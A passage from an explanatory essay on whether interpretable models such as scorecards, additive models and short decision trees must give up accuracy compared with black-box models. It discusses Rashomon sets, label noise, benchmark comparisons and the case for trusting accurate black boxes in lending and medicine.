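where F is the class of models, L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest such error, and θ is the margin. If the best tree is wrong about 28 per cent of past loans and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that is wrong about at most 29 per cent. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to the set.

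### From many good models to a simple one

Treating the simple models as a random sample from the richer class shows why a large Rashomon set might contain one. If one model in 100 in the richer class is good, the chance that 459 randomly chosen models are all bad is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1 per cent, so a simple class of that size would almost certainly include a good one. Semenova and colleagues did similar calculations that also allow for misleading training data. For a richer class of 100,000 models, 526 simple ones are enough for 99 per cent confidence if the Rashomon ratio is 1 per cent. If the ratio is 0.1 per cent, it takes 5,156.

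They acknowledge that this is artificial, because nobody chooses simple models at random. Short scorecards have a lot in common, so all of them could be in a part of the richer class that contains no good models.

Their more realistic argument has two conditions:

- Every good model in the richer class has a simple model within some small distance δ of it, where distance measures how much the outputs differ.
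- Error changes smoothly, so that two models a distance δ apart differ in error by at most K·δ, for some constant K.

If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, meaning a model together with everything in the richer class within δ of it, then the set contains at least one good simple model. This is because the model at the centre has a simple neighbour inside the ball, and every model in the ball is good. If the set contains four such balls that don't overlap, it contains at least four good simple models.

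This argument depends mostly on the assumption that simple models are close to good complex ones. If they are, even the most accurate model has a simple neighbour whose error is at most K·δ higher, whether the Rashomon set is large or small. A large set offers more simple models to choose from, but if the assumption is false, even a huge set could contain no simple model.

Rudin and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable, since shallow decision trees can approximate deeper ones. They also cite a proof that a boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many trees, is always equivalent to a single tree. But the equivalent tree is deeper and may be far too large to read.

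How closely a simple model can approximate a complex one depends heavily on the number of inputs. Semenova and colleagues list a result for models that divide the input space into a fixed grid of N cells and give one output per cell. For suitably smooth functions, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. Halving that error takes twice as many cells with one input and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many with ten. A tree can do much better by using small cells only where they are needed, but there is no general guarantee that it will.

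Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice, so they suggest an indirect sign. If several very different methods perform about equally well on a dataset without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth searching for a simple model in it.

### From noise to simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, point to label noise as a reason so many datasets might have large Rashomon sets. Label noise is the randomness in the correct answer that remains when all the inputs are known. For example, two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes because one loses a job. Studies they cite estimate label noise in real datasets at 8 to 38.5 per cent.

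Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error less certain. If a model is wrong with probability e, the variance of its error on a single case is e(1−e). For a model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, this is 0.0475. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, the same model is wrong 23 per cent of the time, and the variance is 0.177.
2. A larger variance allows a larger gap between a model's error on the training data and its error on new cases. One term in their bound on this gap grows with the square root of the variance, so it would nearly double in this example.
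3. The analyst discovers the gap by testing models on held-back cases, and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good. By the earlier argument, some even simpler models may then be good as well.

When they added noise to four real datasets, testing on held-back cases did lead to shallower trees. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the models became more complex. They also proved the fourth step for decision trees, assuming that some features are of little use and that every leaf of a good tree classifies clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly. But they say the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

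The third step depends on how much data the analyst has. The variance term in the bound also shrinks with the square root of the number of training cases, so four times as much data roughly halves it. A lender with millions of past loans therefore has less reason to simplify its model than a hospital with records of 300 patients.

A simpler model isn't always interpretable. Semenova and colleagues found that noise reduces the number of trees that works best in a boosted model, but people still couldn't follow a model cut from 500 trees to 100.

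### How much noise shrinks the gap

A small calculation separates the effect of noise from the effect of limited data. Suppose a true rule determines who will repay a loan, except that chance events flip each outcome with probability q, which is less than one half. A black box has learned the true rule perfectly, while a simple rule disagrees with the true rule on a share d of cases.

The black box is right whenever the outcome doesn't flip, so its accuracy is 1 − q. Where the simple rule agrees with the true rule, it is also right with probability 1 − q. Where it disagrees, it is right only if the outcome flips, which has probability q. Its accuracy is therefore

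(1 − d)(1 − q) + d·q = 1 − q − (1 − 2q)·d,

and the gap between the two models is (1 − 2q)·d. If the simple rule disagrees with the true rule on 5 per cent of cases, the figures are:

| Share of outcomes flipped, q | Accuracy of black box | Accuracy of simple rule | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% | 5 |
| 10% | 90% | 86% | 4 |
| 20% | 80% | 77% | 3 |
| 40% | 60% | 59% | 1 |

The gap shrinks because a flipped outcome sometimes makes the simple rule right by luck. But it doesn't disappear unless q reaches one half, at which point no rule can predict the outcome better than chance. With 20 per cent noise and 100,000 applicants, the simple rule would still make about 3,000 more mistakes.

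Noise can still bring the simple rule into the Rashomon set. If the margin θ is four points, the rule is outside the set without noise but inside it at 20 per cent noise, though it is no closer to the true rule. So whether a simple model is "in the Rashomon set" depends on the size of the margin.

In practice, the black box learns from limited data and won't find the true rule exactly. If it disagrees with the true rule on a share e of cases, the accuracy gap becomes (1 − 2q)·(d − e), where q is the noise rate and d is the share of cases on which the simple rule disagrees with the true rule. With d and e both at 5 per cent, the two models are equally accurate. If e is 7 per cent instead and noise is 20 per cent, the simple rule is better by 1.2 percentage points. The first three steps of the noise argument matter here because noise makes it easier for a flexible model to learn chance patterns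 in the training data. Noise can remove the trade-off if it damages the complex model's learning enough, but not just by making outcomes random.

### Images and language

When there is almost no noise, the factor (1 − 2q) is close to 1, so any disagreement with the true rule lowers accuracy by almost its full amount. Rudin accepts that low noise makes a large difference. A photograph of a chair always has the same correct label, so a model can in principle be right every time. Rudin counts computer vision and language processing among these low-noise problems, and says that very complex neural networks dominate both.

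Breiman's results partly fit this account. Forests had a large advantage over single trees on handwritten digits, which people can usually read easily, and a small one on diabetes, where even the forest misclassified about 24 per cent of cases. But on a dataset of glass types, the forest was wrong 22 per cent of the time and still beat the tree by 8.4 percentage points. That high error rate may come from too little data rather than label noise, since the dataset had six classes and only 214 samples.

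Rudin and colleagues also describe a case where many methods do well without noise. If the classes are very different from one another, as in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, almost any type of model can separate them.

Language is harder to classify as noisy or not noisy than Rudin suggests. Every reader may be able to tell whether a review is favourable, but the next word of a text is often uncertain even to someone who has read everything before it. Yet large neural networks predict that word much better than short rules do. A simple model can therefore compete on noisy data only if some simple rule comes close to the best possible predictions, and nobody has found such a rule for raw text or pixels. Rudin's earlier claim that complex models often have no advantage was mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as income or age.

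Large neural networks also have a Rashomon effect. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), many networks can perform equally well while computing their outputs in different ways. All of them may be enormous, so the effect gives no reason to expect a small one among them. The paper's approach is to restrict training so that it produces a network with more interpretable parts, which could be easier to understand without being small.

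### Imitating an existing model

Suppose the bank has already chosen a neural network and wants a scorecard that gives the same outputs. The network always gives the same score to the same application, so its outputs are labels without noise. Rudin and colleagues note that a complicated function with no noise can have an extremely small Rashomon set. They conclude that simplifying an existing model will generally involve a trade-off, even when predicting the real outcomes does not.

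In the loan example, suppose the network disagrees with the true rule on 5 per cent of applicants, and the scorecard disagrees with it on a different 5 per cent. With 20 per cent noise, both are right about 77 per cent of applicants, but they disagree with each other on 10 per cent. The bank could replace the network with the scorecard without losing accuracy. If it used the scorecard to explain the network's decisions, however, one explanation in ten would be for a decision the network didn't make.

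An interpretable model may match a black box's accuracy even if it cannot reproduce the black box's outputs. This weakens the claim that no interpretable model can match a given black box, because a bank that is free to choose a new model needs to match only the accuracy.

### What the complexity bounds prove

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) tries to prove limits on how well a simple explanation can match a complex model. Rao treats an explanation as a second function that takes the same inputs as the model and approximates its outputs. He measures the complexity of a function f by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

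One theorem formalizes Rudin's point that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation can be computed by a program clearly shorter than any program that computes the model, it must differ from the model on at least one input, because otherwise its program would compute the model too.

The theorem guarantees only a single difference. A model could apply a short scorecard to all but 1,000 of a billion possible applications and take arbitrary verdicts for those 1,000 from a stored list. The scorecard alone would be a much shorter program, and it would agree with the model on at least 99.9999 per cent of applications.

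Rao also uses a grid with one output per cell to show how the length of an explanation can grow with the number of inputs. The grid gives an upper limit, since a cleverer explanation might be much shorter. If real cases fill only a small part of the input space, far fewer cells are enough. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 measurements per case may vary in only about ten independent ways, and the difficulty then depends on those ten.

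Rao gives a matching lower limit on error for smooth functions, but it can hold only for the hardest of them. For example, a model that gives every applicant the same score is smooth, and one short sentence describes it without error.

Another theorem concerns functions whose yes-or-no outputs are completely random. Rao states that explanations of these functions must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs, even if they are almost as long as the full table of outputs, but the proof works only for explanations up to about 18 per cent of that length. Trained models are also far from random, because a model that had learned no regularities would be useless on new cases.

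Rao concludes from such results that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error at once. This goes beyond what the theorems establish, because a model can differ from its explanation on one input while the average error stays negligible.

All these bounds measure how well an explanation matches a fixed model, not how accurately a different, simpler model could predict loans or illnesses. They also assume that a short program is easy to understand, which is often untrue. A few lines of code can compute the millionth digit of pi, but nobody can tell what the digit will be just by reading them.

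### What counts as simple

Breiman and Rudin disagree partly because they mean different things by a simple model. Rudin thinks Breiman had in mind mainly linear models and the trees that CART produces. She also counts additive models and carefully optimized trees as simple, as long as they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper.

These models can be much more accurate than Breiman's. In a linear model of the risk that someone will commit another crime, each extra year of age has to change the score by the same amount. An additive model can have a curve for age that falls steeply at first and then levels off, which Rudin considers more realistic. CART's weakness is that it chooses the branches of a tree by rules of thumb, without searching for the best tree overall. Newer programs do search for it and often finish within minutes, but Breiman didn't have the computers for this. Rudin objects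 that Breiman blamed decision trees in general for the failings of one method of growing them.

Breiman heard a similar objection at the time from Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair Isaac (now FICO) and commented on the 2001 paper. Hoadley had found that scorecards with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on test data, and that one of them slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that Hoadley's case was an exception, but Rudin believes it is the norm.

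The trade-off shrinks as the definition of a simple model broadens, because the best model in a larger class is at least as accurate as the best model in a smaller class within it. For harder datasets, Rudin and colleagues suggest additive models with terms for pairs of features, or several small models whose outputs feed into another one. As these models grow more complicated, the people who need them will eventually be unable to understand them.

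Rudin's 2019 paper treats interpretability as dependent on the field of use and offers no universal definition. It cites the finding that people can keep only seven things, give or take two, in mind at once. Hoadley's scorecards are well over that limit. An applicant can look up one characteristic at a time and see how many points it adds. But a regulator who suspects that the characteristics together stand in for foreign birth has to consider all 36 at once.

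## What measurements show about the cost of interpretability

How much accuracy a bank gives up by using a readable model depends on the data and on the model it chooses, which can be anything from a tree with four leaves to a scorecard with 36 characteristics. Most experiments use tables, in which each row is a case and each column a feature such as income. On tables, the best readable models come close to boosted trees in accuracy. Boosted trees were the standard black boxes for such data for many years, but a newer type of black box is now well ahead of both. On images and text, no readable model comes close to the strongest systems.

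### How an explainable boosting machine works

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, appears in most of the comparisons on tables. It is an additive model, with one curve for each feature and extra terms for a few groups of features, usually pairs. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, write the general form as

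g(E[y|x]) = β + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ f_I(x_I),

where β is a starting value, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and f_I is the term for a group of features I. The function g converts the expected outcome to the scale on which the model adds. For a yes-or-no outcome, a sum of s usually corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A loan applicant's risk might come from these numbers:

| Term | Contribution |
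|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 |
| Income | −0.4 |
| Debts | +1.1 |
| Years in the same job | +0.2 |
| Income and debts together | +0.3 |
| Sum | −1.8 |

The probability of default is 1/(1 + e^1.8), or about 14 per cent. SHAP's credits also add up to a model's output, but SHAP calculates them afterwards. An EBM produces its output by adding up its contributions, so anyone can look up what a different income would have added.

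Training starts with flat curves. The program grows a small decision tree that uses only income to predict the remaining errors, and adds a small fraction of its output, perhaps a hundredth, to the income curve. It then does the same for debts and each of the other features, and repeats the cycle for thousands of rounds. The trees for each feature add up to a curve shaped like a staircase.

Small steps help when features overlap, because they divide the correction almost evenly between the features. Suppose the data contain income twice, in pounds and in pence, and the remaining error is 1. With steps of a hundredth, the first column's curve corrects 0.01 of the error, the second column's curve corrects a hundredth of the remaining 0.99, and they continue in turn, ending up with shares of 0.5025 and 0.4975. With full steps, the first column's curve would correct the whole error, and the second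 column would seem irrelevant.

The program then looks for pairs of features that reduce the remaining errors. With 30 features there are 435 possible pairs, so it ranks them with a quick test and keeps only a few. One pair term is enough to represent the score 10·a·b, which curves that each depend on a single feature can't represent.

XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used black boxes, also add up many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. But a single tree can test income, then debts, then age, so the trees don't add up to a few curves that a person could plot.

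### Additive models against boosted trees

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, tested seven additive models on 20 datasets, half with yes-or-no outcomes and half with numerical ones. They compared these models with linear models, decision trees and five black boxes: random forests, XGBoost, the similar program CatBoost, and two neural networks. The additive models were about as accurate as the black boxes. An earlier study by several of the same researchers, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, compared five additive models with six traditional methods and also found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

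Twenty datasets is a small sample, and one member of the team, Mathias Kraus, helped create IGANN, one of the leading additive models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that researchers often compare models when introducing a new one, which can unintentionally favour the new model.

Jia and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the EBM, on numerical predictions from a public collection called PMLB. They used only small tables, with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. On each dataset they ranked six models by average error and then averaged the ranks:

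| Model | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| TabPFN, a pretrained neural network | 1.63 |
| EBM | 2.26 |
| XGBoost | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | 4.33 |
| PyGAM, another additive model | 4.65 |
| Decision tree | 4.78 |

Jia and colleagues used a black box, TabPFN, to choose which features the EBM would combine. They first fitted TabPFN to the data. For each row, they hid different combinations of features, watched how TabPFN's output changed, and noted which features acted together. They gave the EBM the four groups that turned up most often, each with at most three features. The finished EBM runs without TabPFN, so people can still read it, although a term for three features is hard to draw. Although the team included Rich Caruana, who helped develop EBMs, it averaged only four copies of each EBM, trained on different samples of the data. *InterpretML* (2019), which describes the software,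 recommends 100, so the EBM may not have performed as well as it could.

An average rank doesn't measure how large the differences between models are. Suppose model A has an error of 10 on each of ten datasets, and model B has an error of 10.1 on nine of them and 5 on the tenth. A's average rank is 1.1 and B's is 1.9, but B's average error is lower, at 9.59. The ranks of 2.26 and 3.30 therefore show that the EBM usually beat XGBoost on these small tables, but not by how much.

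Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) used a much larger collection of 300 datasets in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. Their own additive model, CoGA²M, builds its curves from splines, which are smooth pieces joined end to end. It ranked 7th of 32 methods on both yes-or-no outcomes and outcomes with more than two classes, and 11th of 29 on numerical ones. They describe all three ranks as in the top third, though 11th of 29 is just outside it.

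The model's settings weren't tuned for each dataset, so it might do better still. But it has a term for every feature and every pair of features. For a table with 30 features, a regulator would have 30 curves and 435 surfaces to inspect, though many of the surfaces may be nearly flat because training penalizes unnecessary terms.

### What tabular foundation models changed

TabPFN, the winner on the small tables, is a tabular foundation model, a type of black box that Kruschel and colleagues didn't test. Such a model is a large neural network trained on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones, before anyone uses it. A bank would give it past loans and their outcomes together with a new application, and the network would predict the new loan's outcome without further training.

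These models now lead TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that *TabArena* (2025) introduced. The benchmark gives each method an Elo rating, as in chess. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that the difference between two ratings determines how often one method should beat the other, and that a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of winning with a lead of D points is

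1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

TabArena also reports how far each method is from the best one on each dataset. A gap of 20 per cent means that the best method's error was, on average, 20 per cent lower. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the full ranking from October 2026, which includes these methods:

| Method | Elo rating, all datasets | Gap to best, 13 datasets with numerical outcomes | Gap to best, 38 datasets with classes |
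|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,948 | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 10.6% | 19.3% |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 11.1% | 20.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 16.4% | 22.1% |
| Linear model | 988 | 38.7% | 32.1% |

The EBM came 58th of 99 entries, many of which are the same method with different settings. XGBoost leads the EBM by 105 points, so the EBM should beat it on about 35 per cent of datasets. Kumo-Tabular leads the EBM by 703 points, so the EBM should beat it on about 2 per cent.

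The last two columns show roughly how large those wins are. On datasets with classes, the best error was about 78 per cent of the EBM's and 80 per cent of XGBoost's. Dividing the first figure by the second puts XGBoost's error about 2 per cent below the EBM's. The same calculation puts LimiX-2's error about 19 per cent below the EBM's. On numerical outcomes, XGBoost's error is about 6 per cent lower than the EBM's and Kumo-Tabular's about 16 per cent lower. These figures are approximate because they come from averages of ratios.

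For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena scores models by AUC, so the error is the distance from a perfect score of 1. If a lender's EBM has an AUC of 0.80, a 2 per cent lower error would raise it to about 0.804, and a 19 per cent lower error to about 0.838. Selbæk and Hammer found AUCs of 0.917 for black boxes and 0.900 for an additive model, so by this measure the black boxes' error was about 17 per cent lower.

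Replacing XGBoost with an EBM reduces accuracy only slightly on many tables, but choosing an EBM over the best foundation model reduces it considerably more. The accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model grows as black boxes improve, even if the interpretable models stay the same. In *TabArena*'s June 2025 ranking, LightGBM's average gap to the best method was 8.3 per cent, and by October 2026 it was 17.1 per cent. LightGBM was already an established program, so stronger competitors probably account for most of the increase.

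This result also limits how much noise can explain. If noise alone had kept boosted trees and EBMs from predicting better, no new model could have beaten them by so much. Many of these tables must have contained patterns that the older methods missed.

Kumo-Tabular's lead over XGBoost is smaller on BeyondArena, a harder benchmark. Some of its 142 datasets have test cases that come from later periods than the training cases, or from different groups. Cheng and colleagues report a lead of 316 points there, compared with 598 on TabArena, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the pools of competing methods differ. No EBM is among the 41 entries.

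Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, made part of a foundation model readable without losing accuracy. They replaced its last step so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ,

where yᵢ is the outcome of past case i and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose the model gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three past borrowers, and the first and third defaulted. The new applicant's risk is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. On 55 datasets, the altered models performed about as well as ordinary foundation models.

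The bank can now see which borrowers determined the score and check their files. It still can't see why the model considers them similar to the applicant, because the network that measures similarity is opaque. Miftachov and colleagues measure how easy a prediction is to inspect by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of past cases that matter. In this example it is 2.8. If the weight were spread evenly over 1,000 borrowers, the perplexity would be 1,000, and checking all their files would be impractical.

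### When the new cases are unlike the old ones

A model that does well in trials may do badly elsewhere, as the tank network did in the snow. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested whether an additive model would lose less accuracy than LightGBM on test cases from a region missing from the training data.

To create such tests, they removed a block of cases from the middle of a dataset, trained a simple model on the rest and measured how badly it predicted the missing block. An evolutionary algorithm then moved the block to make the predictions worse. Of the 48 datasets, 40 gave usable tests. They compared CoGA²M with LightGBM on 22 of these, leaving out those on which both models failed or both still did very well.

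Both models did worse on the missing regions, but CoGA²M's R² fell by an average of 0.247 less than LightGBM's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.048 to 0.488. The additive model lost less on 18 of the 22 datasets, though its advantage was usually modest. Two datasets, on laptop prices and treasury data, contribute more than 60 per cent of the total difference. On laptop prices, LightGBM's R² fell by 2.74 and CoGA²M's by 0.62. Without these two datasets, the average advantage would be about 0.10, and the median over all 22 is 0.12.

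The spline models' advantage over LightGBM may not come from their additive structure. If the training data include borrowers aged 20 to 40 and 60 to 80, a tree has no cases to show it how risk changes between 40 and 60. It predicts a flat line there, perhaps with one sudden step, whereas a spline draws a smooth curve across the gap, which is often closer to the truth. An explainable boosting machine is also additive but builds its curves from trees, so it might do no better than LightGBM, though Dimitriadis and colleagues didn't test one.

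The test also covers only one kind of change, in which the cases are new but the relation between features and outcome stays the same. If a recession made high income a weaker predictor of repayment, a smooth curve fitted to old data would be wrong too.

### The computing time that simple models need

Simple models can take a lot of work to find. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, with more than 700,000 training runs. Their results show how much the choice among interpretable models matters. The study tested no black boxes, so it doesn't measure what a bank loses by giving one up.

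The choice of method matters a lot for numerical outcomes. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, usually did best, and a dataset's properties helped predict the best method. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was reliably better than the others and the dataset's properties gave little guidance, so a lender would have to try several.

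Methods designed to produce especially sparse models, meaning models with few parts, took significantly longer to train. Billa and colleagues call this an "interpretability tax". Decision trees show why it arises. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no features, and every route through the tree asks three different questions. The usual method picks the best first question, then the best question for each branch, and so on, which takes 20 + 2·19 + 4·18 = 130 comparisons. But the best first question on its own may not belong to the best tree. The number of possible trees is

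20 · (19 · 18²)² = 757,926,720.

A program such as GOSDT, one of the methods in the comparison, finds the best tree without checking every tree, because it can prove that whole groups of trees are worse than one it has already found. It still needs far more computation than a program that makes 130 comparisons.

The bank needs extra computing time whenever it trains a model, but using the finished tree takes almost no time, and an applicant can follow it by hand. A few extra hours would hardly matter to a lender that retrains once a year.

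### Readable networks for images and text

The additive models that perform competitively on tables are of little use for pictures. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) explain that the columns of a table have no natural order. The income and age columns can switch places without any loss of information, but rearranging the pixels of a photograph destroys the picture. A 100-by-100-pixel picture has 10,000 features and almost 50 million pairs of them. Even with a term for every pair, an additive model would struggle to recognize an eye, which is a pattern of many pixels that can appear anywhere.

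Researchers have therefore tried to make neural networks themselves more readable. In 2020, Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models for images. The network first estimates features that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the species from those estimates alone. On bird photographs and knee X-rays, they reported accuracy competitive with that of ordinary networks. The main extra work was labelling the concepts in the training images before training. The part of the network that turns pixels into concepts remained opaque.

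OpenAI researchers tried a stricter constraint on language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most of a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as choosing the correct mark to close a quotation in computer code, they could isolate a small part of the network that performed the task and follow its steps.

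The constraint made the models less capable. A larger model could recover some of the lost ability while staying equally interpretable, but the researchers couldn't yet keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Leading language models are far larger, and none is interpretable by design.

Seet and colleagues describe a related method by Liu and colleagues, called brain-inspired modular training. It gives every neuron a position and penalizes long connections, so neurons that work together end up close together. The networks became more modular and lost only a little accuracy. But Liu and colleagues tried the method only on small tasks, so their result is weak evidence that large language models, which have to combine far more information, would lose as little.

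A lender can measure how much accuracy an interpretable model loses by training an EBM, which is interpretable, and XGBoost, which is not, on the same loans and comparing their errors. The loss is harder to measure for language because the most capable language models have no interpretable equivalent.

### Waiting for pictures of black holes

Some scientists use slower methods where an opaque model could do the job quickly, so lost time is one disadvantage of their choice. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) examines the work of the Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world that together act like one Earth-sized telescope.

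The telescopes sample only a small part of the radio signal, and the data are noisy, so many different images fit the same observations. To choose among them, researchers have to add assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be, and then check that those assumptions haven't determined the result.

Producing images of a black hole takes years. The first picture of the one in the galaxy M87 came out in 2019 from data collected in 2017. Researchers published a second in 2024 from 2018 data, and another in 2025 from 2021 data. In most years, the telescopes have observed for only about a week. A planned extension would observe for about three months a year at first and later all year, which could provide roughly 50 times as much observing time as now.

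A neural network could process the data much faster. Doboszewski and Elder accept such networks as long as other methods provide an independent check, and in that case they see little need to make the networks interpretable. The time saved depends on how much checking is necessary. If researchers also had to reconstruct every image by the slower methods, the backlog would remain.

Some of the slower methods are opaque too. Researchers interpret images of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy by comparing them with simulations of hot plasma in strong gravity. Doboszewski and Elder argue that these simulations are opaque because researchers don't fully understand why they succeed in some respects and fail in others. A network trained on the simulations would have the same problem, even if the network itself were readable. Faster code could also reduce the delay without machine learning.

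### How researchers measure interpretability

Accuracy has fairly standard measures, but interpretability does not. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) observes that interpretability in linear models often means sparsity, and that many definitions of interpretability have a "know it when you see it" quality. Kruschel and colleagues judged interpretability by six criteria, including sparsity, smoothness and whether people can plot the model. Billa and colleagues think there is no objective way to compare the interpretability of very different kinds of models, such as trees and formulas, so they compared the methods mainly by accuracy.

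A model labelled "interpretable" can still take a lot of work to understand. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) presents a neural network whose output is a weighted sum of features described by short rules. One rule, for predicting income, selects unmarried people aged 37 or under who are below a certain level of education. The network did better than a decision tree on all seven datasets tested and was close to XGBoost on most of them. It trailed XGBoost most on a dataset of forest types, scoring 0.878 to XGBoost's 0.942 on a measure that gives every class equal weight.

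Elhadri and colleagues call the network fully interpretable. An average decision involves about three active features on a dataset of spam emails, which a person can easily check, but 115 on the forest data. Each rule has only about two conditions, but understanding one decision on the forest data would mean reading 115 rules and adding up their weights. A separate program produces the rules after training, and they often describe only some of the cases that activate a feature. For some features, the program finds no rule.

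Sparsity can also make a model seem easier to understand than it is. A model with only two features won't mean much to a patient who doesn't know what either feature is. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, asked people to rate how well they understood the features in two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and the other about physical signs of smoking. They took the ten most useful features in each dataset, built models on the five that people understood best, and compared these with models built on the five most useful. They report that accuracy stayed high. The participants were volunteers, not the people who would receive the explanations, and the researchers have not yet tested whether users find the new explanations more helpful.

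In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell and colleagues took a more direct approach and tested what people could do with a model, using two problems from public policy. They asked people to predict a model's output, identify its most important feature, and say how well they felt they understood it. They found no simple inverse relation between accuracy and explainability. By these tests, black boxes could be as easy to understand as models usually called interpretable. One possible reason they gave is that extra information about a model can confuse people and make them worse at the tasks it was meant to help with.

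## Whether accuracy is reason enough to rely on a black box

A hospital or a bank might decide that it doesn't need to understand a model as long as the model is accurate. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because evidence shows they work, without knowing how. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies a patient's mood.

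The philosopher Alex John London applied this reasoning to medical AI in 2019. Buijsman (2026) reports in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that London concluded people shouldn't put explanation ahead of accuracy in fields where they know little about the underlying causes. A less accurate system misses more diseases and sends more healthy patients for needless tests. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London adds that health professionals routinely overestimate their ability to predict and undervalue statistical methods.

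### The case for trusting a reliable system

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, a theory under which people are justified in believing a system's results if they come from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is "dose-AI", an imaginary black box that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Medical staff can't follow its workings, but its reliability justifies them in believing that a dose is right. The theory "makes no attempts to solve" the opacity itself.

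Reliability here means more than a good test score. Durán and Jongsma take four signs of it from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers have compared the system's outputs with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They have checked that the results don't depend on some arbitrary simplification.
- The system, or others like it, has a record of successes and failures in use.
- Experts in the field have judged the system and its results.

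The last of these can override a test score. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations could justify trust in a black box. A post-hoc explanation usually comes from a second algorithm, which may misrepresent the first, so people need a reason to trust it too. This is a fair warning, but under reliabilism, if tests can justify trust in dose-AI, they can also justify trust in an explanation of it. Selbæk and Hammer's rebuilding test is one way to check an explanation. The warning also doesn't apply to a short decision tree, which needs no second algorithm to explain it. Durán and Jongsma still suggest adding transparency to the list of signs.

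Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that the usual purposes of explanations can be served in other ways. As Buijsman summarizes the argument, a system's reliability can justify believing its output, and people can check for discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups. To combine the system's judgement with their own, they need to know only which features it considered.

The strongest general case for relying on an accurate black box has four premises:

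1. The system is accurate on test cases.
2. It will be about as accurate in use.
3. A more accurate system leads to better decisions.
4. Better outcomes are what matters.

If all four are true, nobody has to know how the system works. But any one of them can be false while the others are true, and each needs its own evidence.

### What a test score establishes

Suppose a hospital tries a diagnostic black box on 1,000 held-back cases, and it is right about 950 of them. If the cases are a random sample, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its true accuracy is

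0.95 ± 1.96·√(0.95·0.05/1000),

or roughly 93.6 to 96.4 per cent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true accuracy in about 95 of every 100 such tests. The calculation requires no knowledge of the mechanism, so a test can establish the accuracy of a black box as firmly as that of a scorecard. But as Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, explains, a test estimates performance on new data from the same distribution, meaning cases that arise in the same way and in the same proportions.

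The interval also describes an average over all patients. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 have a rare condition:

| Patients | Cases | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the rare condition | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Without it | 980 | 942 | 96.1% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The system is wrong about most patients who have the condition. Its overall accuracy doesn't show this because the group is so small. Even if the system had been wrong about all 20 of these patients, its overall accuracy would still have been 94.2 per cent.

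Twenty cases are also too few to measure the group's accuracy well, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 61 per cent. To measure it to within five percentage points, the hospital would need about 370 patients with the condition. If 2 per cent of all patients have the condition, the hospital would have to test more than 18,000 people or look specifically for those who have it.

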